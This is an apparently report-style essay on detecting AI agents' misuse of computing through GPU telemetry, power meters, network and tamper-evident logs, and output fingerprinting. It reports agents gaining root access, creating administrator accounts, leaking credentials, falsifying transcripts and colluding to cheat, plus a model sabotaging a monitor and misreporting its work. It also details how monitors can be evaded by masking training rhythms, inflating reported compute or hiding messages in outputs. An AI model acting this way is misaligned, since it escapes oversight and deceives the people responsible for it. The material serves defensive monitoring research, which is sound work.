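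Newer tests use the GPUs that AI models run on. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 workloads on nine types of GPU and recorded nine standard measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Of these workloads, 867 were training runs (almost half of them disguised), 352 were inference runs and 185 were of other kinds, including 36 of cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and misclassified 3.06% of the non-training work as training.

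The new classifier's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises. The researchers had designed these using knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings and left them out of the new classifier's training data. One of their two scenarios resembles a company's own cluster, because a cloud provider's customer controls the software but not the host machine, much as an agent does.

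Rahman and Tajdari looked for training disguised as something else, including as mining. In a case like ROME's, however, a developer would want to find mining on GPUs that should be training. It could flag any of these GPUs that the classifier labels as doing something else, but the classifier missed 1.1% of real training. If 10,000 GPUs were all training, each check would wrongly flag about 110 of them. The tests also didn't include a small mining program sharing a GPU with a large training run.

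Finer measurements can show what kind of work a GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made five-second recordings of an H200 GPU's power use, 930 genuine and 680 adversarial, across 17 AI models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their sensor read the GPU's power cables 10 million times a second and could separate training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, but few operators would fit one to every GPU.

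In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much could be learned from a single slow power meter for a whole facility. In large training runs, the GPUs compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, adding a regular oscillation to the facility's power draw. Inference has no such shared cycle because it serves many requests at different stages.

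The rhythm drifts when hardware slows down or heats up, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers' detector follows it instead. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}\lvert k_j-k_{j-1}\rvert\right]$$

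$N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency chosen in frame $j$, and $L$ is how far that frequency stands out. The last term subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$, for every step from one frequency to the next. A real rhythm whose frequency changes slowly keeps a high score, but random peaks do not, because connecting them takes too many jumps.

All of the data were simulated. One large workload used 90% of the computing power, with small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, and the detector had to tell whether the large workload was training or inference. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, it detected every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% at the largest drift. The detection rate of a test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% with no drift to 23% with moderate drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each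 over no more than half a second.

The researchers then simulated eight ways for an operator to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle evaded the detector in more than a quarter of windows. The strongest form of this variation hid 73% of windows, but the detector still caught 87% of those runs over a full day. In small training experiments, varying the work this way took 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

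These are good results for a single meter, but the researchers designed the inference workload themselves and haven't checked it against a real facility. The detector also responds to rhythm rather than to training itself. In a separate test, three more elaborate classifiers labelled five kinds of non-training load as training at least 97% of the time. One of these loads was inference with requests arriving in regular waves.

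The obvious use for a developer is on machines reserved for inference, where any large training run would be unexpected. It would help much less on a training cluster, where authorized runs already produce the same rhythm. The hidden run's share of the power was never below 20% in the simulations, whereas 100 diverted GPUs out of 10,000 would be about 1%.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 episodes in a million misuse resources, and a test detects 95% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It will find 9.5 of the bad episodes on average, along with about 1,000 innocent ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

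$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.9\%$$

or fewer than 1 in 100. Amazon's runs created enough sandboxes for about 1.5 million episodes in two weeks, so a test like this would have raised roughly 110 false alarms a day there. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

A second record can do more than a better threshold. Suppose the first test uses processor time and the second uses network connections, each with the same error rates, and staff investigate only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the results change like this:

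| Alarm rule, per million episodes | Bad episodes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent records | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
| Two records that share 5% of false alarms | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |

This approach misses an average of 0.5 more bad episodes per million. It would also fail to catch misuse that leaves a trace in only one of the records, so a violation of a fixed rule should still raise an alarm by itself.

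It is hard to make the two tests independent, as the last row shows. Installing a large package uses a lot of processor time and opens new connections, so one harmless event could set off both tests. Two measures of the same GPU, such as its power and its temperature, would be even less independent. It is better to pair a resource record with something that goes wrong for different reasons, such as the episode's transcript. The second check can be much slower and more thorough because it only needs to cover the thousand or so episodes that the first one flagged.

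Repeated readings from one instrument can also build a case. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would give Kimpson and colleagues' power detector about three false alarms a day. To judge a whole day, they keep a running score and multiply it after each window by

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

where $p$ is roughly the share of normal windows that look at least as suspicious. A window in the top 1% multiplies the score by 5, and an average one by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000, which would take five top-1% windows in a row. In 2,000 simulated days of normal operation, this happened three times. The calculation assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent, and the researchers warn that a real facility may have a persistent background load that triggers them together.

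The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the misuse is, which nobody knows beforehand. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board, out of tens of thousands. If the total was 50,000, the same single test would have flagged about 1,140 of those agents and 49 that hadn't used it, so 96% of its alarms would have been real. An operator who learned to ignore the test when misuse was rare might have kept ignoring it after it became reliable. A sudden rise in the number of alarms is therefore worth investigating even when most individual alarms are not.

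## What the records miss and how they can be defeated

An agent can cause serious harm while using no more computing or network traffic than its task needs, and tests for unexpected use will not flag it. In an experiment published by Anthropic, a model trained to sabotage its work made two tiny edits that stopped a monitoring service from looking for signs of deception and self-preservation in AI outputs. It then reported that it had fixed a memory problem. A real repair would probably have used more computing than the sabotage.

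Tracing misuse through resource records depends on five assumptions: unassigned work looks different from assigned work, every actor has its own identity, the meters cover all the resources involved, the misuse is large enough to notice, and whoever is being measured can't change the record. The sabotage defeated tracing by violating only the first assumption.

### When misuse looks like ordinary work

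After the sabotage, an investigator would still have the changed code and could find the problem in minutes by reading the edits or sending the service a test message that it should flag. The service's alerts would also have stopped, but that could equally mean that the monitored models were behaving well.

A 2026 risk report by Anthropic lists eight main pathways to harm from a misaligned model, including doing deliberately poor work on safety research, hiding flaws in code that would help future models, and poisoning those models' training data. Only two of the eight would clearly need unusual resources: a model copying itself out of the company, and a model running persistently inside the company without permission. To detect deliberately poor work, a developer could give the same task to another model or a person and compare the results. Damage spread thinly over a lot of work is harder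 to find, because work that is only slightly worse than it could have been would probably pass as normal variation.

An unauthorised deployment may look like ordinary use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that agents working inside AI companies could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without any human's knowledge, and that they had a motive to do so. Such agents would use GPUs to generate text, just as authorised agents do, so the GPUs' counters wouldn't distinguish between them. The inference servers' request logs might, because a developer that keeps a list of approved tasks can look for sessions that don't match any of them.

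That comparison fails when an agent does unassigned work inside an approved session. In the OpenAI incident, METR found that some agents sought out others with little of their budget left and persuaded them to spend it on experiments that would help the group cheat, at the risk of failing their own tasks. These experiments used computing from approved episodes of an approved evaluation. Counting each agent's tokens wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because OpenAI had deliberately given some agents very large reasoning budgets. An investigator would have to read the transcripts to learn what the tokens were for.

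### When an action has no single author

Besides sharing a login, OpenAI's agents created their own accounts, including 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's responders removed on 20 July. An account name in a log is therefore useful only if someone can match it to a list of accounts that people approved. If the name isn't on the list, an investigator can still work from the network address or the process that made the request.

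Giving every episode its own credential would solve much of this, but it would identify only the agent that carried out an action. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where any other agent could get them. A perfect record would list each later connection under the agent that made it, but the agent that posted the credentials might appear only as the author of a short message.

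The same is true of agents that assigned work to others. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it, directly or through other agents, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Stopping only the agents that touched Hugging Face could have left a coordinator free to recruit replacements.

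The agents' messages are a second record, which METR used to connect the agents that wrote instructions with those that read them. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. To trace those exchanges, an investigator would need the services' logs as well as the developer's.

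### When the computing happens somewhere else

On 9 July, OpenAI's agents took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and began running code there, though they did not breach Modal's own platform. They later ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers. OpenAI's GPU and processor meters could not have measured that work, because it ran on other companies' machines.

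OpenAI could still have recorded the requests that its agents sent to those machines. But the size of a request is a poor guide to how much work it starts, since a one-line command can keep a server busy for hours. Modal's customer and Hugging Face were better placed to measure the work, so a full account needs records from every organisation involved. If an agent used a machine whose owner kept no logs, the developer might never learn what ran on it.

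New network routes that need a meter can also appear during an incident. On 19 July, agents created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, in OpenAI's cloud account, potentially exposing some internal systems to the internet. A log at the existing gateway would not cover traffic that entered by a new route. However, the cloud provider's inventory of the account would list the load balancers, so an operator could set an alarm for any new route instead of waiting for traffic to appear on it.

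Baker and colleagues warn that a data centre could also bypass its power meters with hidden cables or unmetered backup generators. They suggest checking the metered power against the building's cooling equipment and heat output, because almost all the electricity that computers use becomes heat. This would expose a large hidden supply, but not one that powers only a few extra machines.

### When the misuse is too small to notice

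An extra request barely changes the power use of a busy inference server. In measurements by Luo and colleagues, each additional request in a batch of 256 added an average of about 0.025 joules per step, or 0.3% of the batch's energy. Power readings therefore wouldn't reveal a single unauthorised request in such a batch. The server's schedule log would list the request, because the server has to track every request it generates text for.

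Misuse can also add up to a large total while staying small in each sandbox. If each of the 26,000 sandboxes in an average Amazon run used 10 extra seconds of processor time, the total would be about 72 hours, but no sandbox would stand out from the others. An operator could detect this by comparing the run's average processor time per sandbox with that of an earlier checkpoint on the same tasks. Detecting misuse spread over months calls for running totals, because the count checked against a daily threshold resets every day.

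A single small event leaves no pattern in the records. If an agent sends one short message to a permitted destination, the connection may be recorded, but nobody has a reason to look at the record. A proxy that logs full requests lets an investigator search their contents later, once other evidence raises suspicion.

Baker and colleagues consider measurements from outside the chip most suitable when a small undeclared share of computing is not a major concern. They expect this to be true in the early stages of an oversight system, because a given AI capability needs less computing over time and the total supply of computing keeps growing. A 1% measurement error could therefore hide a more capable AI system each year.

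### When an agent can write to the record

METR's investigators found small-scale falsification in some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts. A record that an agent can influence is therefore weak evidence on its own. It is much stronger if it matches a record the agent couldn't reach, such as the host's log of which programs ran.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false tool results in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. These statements could both be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a stored log. METR also found no agent that managed to edit its transcript afterwards. But even a secure log will contain a false result if the logging system receives one, so the system has to get its information from a source the agent doesn't control.

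The number of falsified transcripts is also a minimum. All the cases METR found were obvious tests, and its automated search missed several that investigators noticed in other ways. METR acknowledges it can't rule out subtler cases, which would be harder to find by design.

The cluster-wide balance of GPU-hours has a similar weakness, because it depends on reports of how much work each job did. If a job's own software overstates its output, fewer GPU-hours appear unexplained. Baker and colleagues call this inflated compute use, and recommend looking for duplicate work and re-running random samples on computers the checker trusts. They think the hardest case is code that includes unnecessary computations, since the checker has to recognise that they are unnecessary. An agent in a sandbox normally can't do any of this to the main training job, but it becomes a risk if developers let agents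 write or run the training code.

### Where to put the meter

An operator can make a record harder to falsify by measuring further from the agent, but the record will be less detailed because a more distant meter combines the activity of more episodes.

| Place | Finest detail it normally gives | What someone must control to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Each command and process | The sandbox |
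| Host | Each sandbox, and each process in a container | The host |
| Network adapter | Traffic of one machine | The adapter's software, which the host may be able to change |
| Switch | Traffic on one cable | The switch or its administrator's account |
| Power supply | Energy used by one server or rack | The meter or its wiring |

The OpenAI incident tested several of these boundaries. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so they could presumably have altered any record made there. When the second agent tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. A log of that refusal kept with the controls would have been outside the agent's reach. The agent soon found a way out through Artifactory, a shared service, so the outer boundary held only for traffic that didn't pass through such a service.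 On 19 July, agents gained root access to one of the underlying host machines, so records on that host were no longer safe either.

Outside verifiers also have to choose between coverage and ease of installation. According to Baker and colleagues, a device on each AI chip's own connections would capture the most traffic, but installing it would require modifying hardware that moves terabytes per second. A device between servers handles roughly 100 gigabytes per second and is easier to add, but it misses traffic between chips in the same server. Even at that lower rate, storing everything would fill a 1-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds, so the device would have to take samples or analyse the data as it passes. If the servers encrypt the data, the verifier would also need the key to read it.

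A few standard electricity meters can measure the power use of a whole data centre, but measuring each chip's use precisely may require thousands of sensors built into the servers. A company monitoring its own agents has little reason to install these sensors, since it can read the chips' counters directly and roughly check them against readings from the rack's power supply.

The best arrangement is probably to keep a detailed meter close to the agent and a cruder one further away, and compare their totals regularly. The comparison works only if different people or systems administer the two meters, because otherwise someone with one stolen password could alter both records to match.

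### Logs that reveal tampering

An append-only log allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. Anyone who can change the log's permissions can remove that protection, so the log should be on a separate machine with its own administrators and credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over an entire cluster, along with access tokens for the service that stored the company's secrets. A log under the same administration would have been at risk.

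OpenAI copied the message board, an important piece of evidence, on 20 July from a service over which agents had held administrator rights. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board, because it saw them try to delete or edit messages and fail. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July, when the agents had the most access.

Even with a separate log server, new entries spend some time on the machine that produced them. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a system called Nitro that makes tampering during this time detectable. Nitro runs in the Linux kernel using eBPF. For each log entry, it calculates a tag, a short code that depends on the entry, a secret key and the previous tag:

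$$T_i = \mathrm{Sign}(K_i, M_i, T_{i-1})$$

Here $M_i$ is the entry, $K_i$ is the key and $T_i$ is the new tag. Nitro immediately overwrites the key with a new one. An auditor who knows the starting secret can recreate every key and recalculate the final tag from the entries that arrived. If someone has changed or removed an entry, the result won't match. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key, which can't produce valid tags for earlier entries.

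If the invented background process had taken control of its host at 14:12, it could not have changed the records of its start at 14:00 or its connection at 14:10 without the auditor noticing, but it could have controlled everything the log recorded from then on. Zhao and colleagues state that the design protects the evidence of how an intruder got in, but not the entries made after the intruder has full control. The separate server can reduce the damage by collecting entries often and raising an alarm if a machine stops sending them.

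Other systems try to prevent tampering, for example by making the machine wait until each entry has been saved to storage that nobody can rewrite. These systems need special hardware, and the waiting slows the machine down.

A correct tag also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an event dropped before signing has no effect on the tag. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their data under conditions in which Nitro lost almost none. An agent could escape such a system without attacking it if a legitimate build on the same machine overloaded the log at the right moment. Operators should therefore count lost entries and treat a large loss as an alert in itself.

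### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Separate administration inside a company protects the records from its agents, but not from the company. An outside verifier may suspect that the company would hide work or rewrite the logs. For this situation, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world, which would record a fingerprint of all the data that passes.

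The gateway first removes places where an operator could hide a message. Some fields in a network packet can hold almost any value, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. If the operator or the verifier chose those numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information.

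The gateway then calculates a hash of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes and asks the operator to produce the matching data at a secure facility, which checks the hash and re-runs the work that supposedly produced the data. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one with $k$ random checks is

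$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 3,200 checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, which matters because proving that a chip contains no hidden functions is extremely hard. At key points, a passive splitter sends part of the light in an optical fibre down a second fibre. The operator can use its copy to confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can use its copy to confirm that the operator hasn't changed them.

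There is still little evidence that the gateway would work. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They note that other engineers have built the main components and run them at such speeds, but nobody has tested the whole device in hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

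Storage looks affordable. One estimate is for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that generates 200 million tokens per second, with every token leaving in its own 200-byte packet. The operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million, and the verifier would keep up to 200 petabytes of hashes. The estimate leaves out the machines that hold the drives, but its data volume is deliberately high, and more efficient packaging could reduce it by orders of magnitude. Hashing larger groups of packets would also save space, and it would prevent the verifier from working out the contents of a very short message by trying every possibility.

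The largest remaining gap is in the model's own answers. A model could often have given several slightly different answers to the same question, and the choice between them can carry a hidden message. Even if the verifier re-runs the work, small differences between runs leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. On a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, this comes to

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}$$

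or 40 megabits. That is five times the 1-megabyte-per-second cap considered earlier, and enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. It assumes that the attacker controls every answer the cluster gives. Making inference exactly repeatable could close most of the gap, and DeepSeek has released software intended to do this.

A much slower channel is probably impossible to close. An operator could encode information in the timing of apparent hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 1,000 bits a day, which is enough to leak a password but too little to steal a model. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, and it can't detect work whose results stay inside the data centre. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the building has no other connection to the outside, including by radio or through its power lines.

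A developer worried about its own agents doesn't need most of this machinery, because it can read the traffic directly. With the gateway, it would also still have to work out which episode sent the traffic, since a hash only identifies a group of packets. Fingerprints could be more useful to an independent investigator. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts it supplied, but had to rely partly on OpenAI's word. If a developer sent an outside party a hash of each transcript as soon as the episode ended, an investigator could later confirm that nobody had changed the transcript since. The hash would not reveal whether the agent had falsified the transcript during the episode.

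## What the accounting costs

A monitor usually runs on the same machines as the work it measures, so it slows that work at least slightly. Zheng, Yu and colleagues measured the slowdown from AgentSight, their eBPF system for matching programs to an agent's reasons for running them. They had the coding agent Claude Code do three tasks on a Linux server, each three times with AgentSight and three times without.

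| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The published average slowdown of 2.9% gives the three tasks equal weight. Over the total running time, the slowdown was 2.4%. Compilation slowed down least, even though a parallel build starts many processes. Recording process starts may therefore slow a job less than intercepting the text that passes between the agent and its model, but with three runs per task, that is only a guess. The two results for writing code differ by 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much. The paper doesn't specify the server's processor or memory, and running times don't include the cost of running AgentSight's second language model.

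AgentSight saves time by filtering events in the kernel and keeping only those from the agent and its descendant processes. An operator who also wanted to catch programs that a system service starts on an agent's behalf would have to record more events, which would probably cause a larger slowdown.

SIREN, which identifies programs on the LUMI supercomputer, saves effort in other ways. Jakobsche and colleagues designed it to collect data from only the first process of a parallel job, since the others normally run the same program. It sends its data in messages that need no confirmation of arrival, so a fault in the monitoring can't hold up a user's work. About 0.02% of jobs, or roughly 3 of 13,448, had gaps because messages went missing. This is a good trade-off for usage statistics. For oversight, collecting data from only the first process is more worrying than losing messages, because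 a different program running only in the job's other processes would leave no record.

Collecting GPU counters should add less overhead, because the hardware updates them whether or not anyone reads them. Rahman and Tajdari, who took nine standard readings per second on nine types of GPU, called this telemetry "zero-overhead" in the title of their study. An operator could check by running the same job with the collector on and off. But in the Samsung training run, the speed per GPU varied by about 1% between set-ups, so one such comparison could easily miss an overhead of 0.1%.

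### Why small delays add up in a large training run

In a synchronised training run, the GPUs repeatedly stop to combine their results and must wait for the slowest to finish, so a delay on one machine delays the whole run.

Suppose a run uses 1,250 machines with eight GPUs each and combines results once a second. On every machine, a monitor interrupts the training program for 10 milliseconds once every 1,000 seconds, at a random time. Each machine loses only 0.001% of its time. But the probability that at least one of the 1,250 machines pauses during any given step is

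$$1 - 0.999^{1250} \approx 71\%$$

so the run loses about 7 milliseconds per second, or 0.7%. That is the work of about 71 GPUs, and roughly 700 times the loss on a single machine. The true loss would be somewhat smaller if some machines normally finish early, because a pause on one of those may cost nothing.

A test on one server, like AgentSight's, therefore can't predict how much a monitor would slow a large synchronised job, so an operator has to test the monitor on the job itself. The operator can reduce the slowdown by making every monitor run at the same moment, so that the pauses overlap and the run loses 0.001% again. Another option is to reserve a processor core for the monitor on each machine, so that it rarely has to interrupt the training program.

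Sandbox servers can tolerate more accounting overhead than GPU machines, because the commands agents run on them often take seconds and the sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. It makes sense to put detailed process tracing there and only light counters on the GPU machines.

### The outage that a telemetry service caused

Machines that all contact the same service at the same moment can overload it. In December 2024, a telemetry service that OpenAI had introduced to make its systems more reliable took down critical services. *Inside OpenAI's December Service Outage*, a summary of the company's incident report, describes how thousands of machines sent requests at once to the servers that control the container scheduler Kubernetes. The requests overloaded those servers, which then broke DNS, the directory that OpenAI's programs used to find one another.

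The telemetry service had passed its tests in a staging environment, where engineers try out changes before using them in production, and the problem appeared only at full scale. A small test can miss a fault like this because the load may grow faster than the cluster. If every machine requests a list of all the machines, the control servers send 10,000 entries in total for 100 machines and 25 million for 5,000 machines, which is 2,500 times the load for a cluster 50 times larger.

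Stored DNS answers also hid the cause, because programs could keep using addresses they had already looked up and the damage became visible only after a delay. The overload hampered the tools needed for the repair. Engineers worked on several fixes at once, including shrinking the clusters, blocking some network access and adding capacity to the control servers.

Per-job accounting could cause the same kind of failure if every collector queried the scheduler to find out which job or episode was using its machine. Princeton's Jobstats avoids this by reading the job number from a file on the machine. Collectors can also take their readings at the same time but stagger when they send them. Whatever the design, an operator should install a new collector on a few machines first and keep a way to switch it off that doesn't depend on the services it might overload.

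The operator must also decide what happens to jobs when the monitoring fails. Stopping a whole training run because a GPU collector has crashed would be expensive and would achieve little. For a sandbox with internet access, it seems reasonable to hold new episodes until recording resumes.

### How much data the records take up

The volume of counter data is easy to estimate:

$$V = n \times m \times s \times b$$

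Here $n$ is the number of machines or chips, $m$ is the number of measurements on each, $s$ is the number of samples per day and $b$ is the number of bytes per value. For 10,000 GPUs with 50 measurements each, one sample per second and 16 bytes per value, this gives

$$10{,}000 \times 50 \times 86{,}400 \times 16 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 0.7 terabytes a day before compression. A year of readings would take up about 252 terabytes. At about €18 per terabyte, the price implied by the hard-drive estimate for the fingerprinting gateway, the drives for one copy would cost about €4,500. Sampling every 30 seconds would reduce the daily volume to 23 gigabytes, and sampling every 100 milliseconds would raise it to 6.9 terabytes.

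The volume of process events depends on what the agents do, so it is harder to predict. AgentSight recorded 521 events while an agent downloaded and built one program. If each of Amazon's roughly 221,000 sandboxes a day produced 500 events of 500 bytes, the total would be about 55 gigabytes a day. That is less data than the GPU counters produced in the previous example, but Amazon's operation is smaller. Collecting process events takes more processing per byte, because the monitor has to act each time one occurs.

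Transcripts can be far larger, and their size depends on how the developer stores them. An agent's request to its model normally includes the whole conversation so far. If an episode has 50 turns of 4 kilobytes each, storing each turn once takes 200 kilobytes, while storing every request in full takes 5.1 megabytes. For 1.5 million episodes, the totals are 0.3 and 7.7 terabytes.

### Paying to read the records

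OpenAI's search for other incidents like the one at Hugging Face gives an idea of what reading records costs. The company published the figures at the end of September 2026. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, quotes its statement that the review uses about 7,000 GPUs "at a cost of over half a million dollars a day". The records total about 50 petabytes, which the GPU counters in the example above would take 198 years to produce. After a broad search, AI models narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators examine each remaining case.

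Half a million dollars a day is about $3 per GPU-hour, so the figure seems to cover mostly computing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing a report in the Guardian, says OpenAI plans to use more computing. If the review lasted 100 days at the September rate, it would cost $50 million, or $1 per gigabyte, about 50 times the price of the hard drives needed to hold the data.

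The review has found activity that totals of resource use would probably have missed. In June, agents accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during training and evaluation. One agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Such research involves visiting many websites, so a few more requests would hardly stand out. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, although it says a notification doesn't mean an agent compromised anything. One month into the review, it hadn't found another compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

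People are too slow to do the initial review themselves. OpenAI estimates that one person would need 66 million years to read 50 petabytes of plain text. Even Anthropic's smaller review of 141,006 evaluation runs would have taken one person about six years of full-time work at five minutes per run. Checking 110 false alarms a day, at 15 minutes each, would also occupy more than three people.

Better identifiers could reduce how much investigators have to read. Suppose a gateway log with episode numbers showed that only 2% of episodes had contacted an address outside an approved list. Investigators could start with those episodes. If they were of average size, they would total about 1 petabyte, and reading them at $1 per gigabyte would cost $1 million instead of $50 million. The saving would be smaller for web research, where most episodes contact outside sites legitimately. The 2% would not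 include an agent that went through a shared mirror unless the mirror's log also had episode numbers.

### What the records reveal about the people who made them

Records detailed enough to investigate an agent also expose the work of the researchers who trained it. A list of jobs can reveal who is working on an unreleased project, how many GPUs it has and whether its runs keep failing. Byte counts can reveal a model's size. At two bytes per parameter, Amazon's 61 GB weight transfers suggest a model with about 30 billion parameters, close to the actual 32 billion.

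Transcripts and full request logs are even more sensitive, because they can contain code, training data and working passwords. Storing all of this in a central log makes the log a valuable target for an intruder or an agent with administrator rights. Sharing the data with another company adds another risk. After a security incident involving Mixpanel, an outside analytics provider, OpenAI warned that exported data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations and user IDs from its developer platform.

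SIREN reduces the exposure by storing fuzzy hashes instead of the programs themselves. During the test on LUMI, it also collected data only from volunteers, and the researchers anonymised the data for their analysis. Hashes work reasonably well for oversight because they can show that two jobs ran similar programs, but an investigator can't tell from a hash what an unfamiliar program did. Relying on volunteers would be unsuitable, because the people running the jobs that most need to be recorded might not volunteer.

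A developer can limit access instead. Security staff might see job numbers, addresses and byte counts at any time, but need a second person's approval to open a transcript. This protects researchers from casual snooping but delays access to transcripts. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the hours after the alert of 19 July 2026, so waiting overnight for approval would have been harmful. To avoid the delay, the developer can allow emergency access without prior approval, provided that the system logs it and someone reviews it afterwards.

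Limiting each investigator to one project is riskier. The violations at Alibaba recurred across several training runs, and an investigator who could search only one run would have found that pattern hard to detect. A compromise is to let investigators search addresses and times across all projects, with code names replacing project names, and ask permission only when they find a match.

### How long to keep the records

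Deleting records early protects privacy and leaves less for an intruder to steal, but investigations often begin late. OpenAI's agents were active on Australian government websites in June, and its review found the first cases in mid-August, at least six weeks later. It found another case, involving a New South Wales government website, on 29 September. A 30-day limit would have deleted the June records before either discovery. A 90-day limit would have kept all of them until mid-August, but they would have been gone by 29 September.

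The record linking each episode to its sandbox, address and policy version takes little storage. At 200 bytes per sandbox, Amazon's 3.1 million sandboxes would need 620 megabytes for two weeks, or about 16 gigabytes for a year. A developer could easily keep these records for several years and delete the bulkier transcripts sooner. An investigator who arrived after the transcripts were deleted could still identify the episode that made a connection, but might never learn why the agent made it. Suspending deletion after an alert helps only with incidents that triggered one.

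Courts can also overrule a deletion policy. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve potentially relevant output. Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that this included private chats and paid output that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI says the newspaper initially demanded 1.4 billion private ChatGPT conversations, which the company successfully resisted. A court could presumably demand training records too, so a company's lawyers may prefer short retention periods for reasons largely unrelated to the price of storage.

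### Cheap and expensive measures compared

The volumes below are rough estimates based on Amazon's 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, except for packet capture, which depends on the network link.

| Measure | Approximate cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Episode identifiers | 620 megabytes for two weeks | Connects other records to an episode |
| Separate credentials | 2.6 new credentials per second | Distinguishes agents that use the same service |
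| Gateway logs | 3.1 gigabytes for two weeks, with ten 100-byte records per sandbox | Destination, time and size of each connection |
| Continuous process tracing | 55 gigabytes a day, plus a slowdown of 0.4–4.9% in AgentSight's tests | Which program ran and what started it |
| Full packet capture | 1.1 petabytes a day for one full 100-gigabit link | The contents of traffic, if they aren't encrypted |

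The first three measures mainly take engineering time. Separate credentials probably take the most, because every shared service has to accept them and new episodes can't start if the system that issues the credentials fails. All three measures still cost far less than a review like the one OpenAI is paying for, and they would make such a review faster.

Continuous process tracing is probably worth the overhead on sandbox servers. If it took 2.9% of their capacity, it would use the equivalent of 11 of Amazon's 378 servers. The overhead is harder to justify on GPU machines, where agents' code shouldn't be running and a small delay can hold up the whole job.

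Full packet capture is the worst value for routine use. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so the operator would store over a petabyte a day that it mostly couldn't read. A proxy that decrypts and logs requests gives more useful information in much less space, although it also decrypts any passwords in those requests. An operator that wants packets can buffer only the last ten minutes, which takes 7.5 terabytes on a full link, and save them when another record triggers an alarm.
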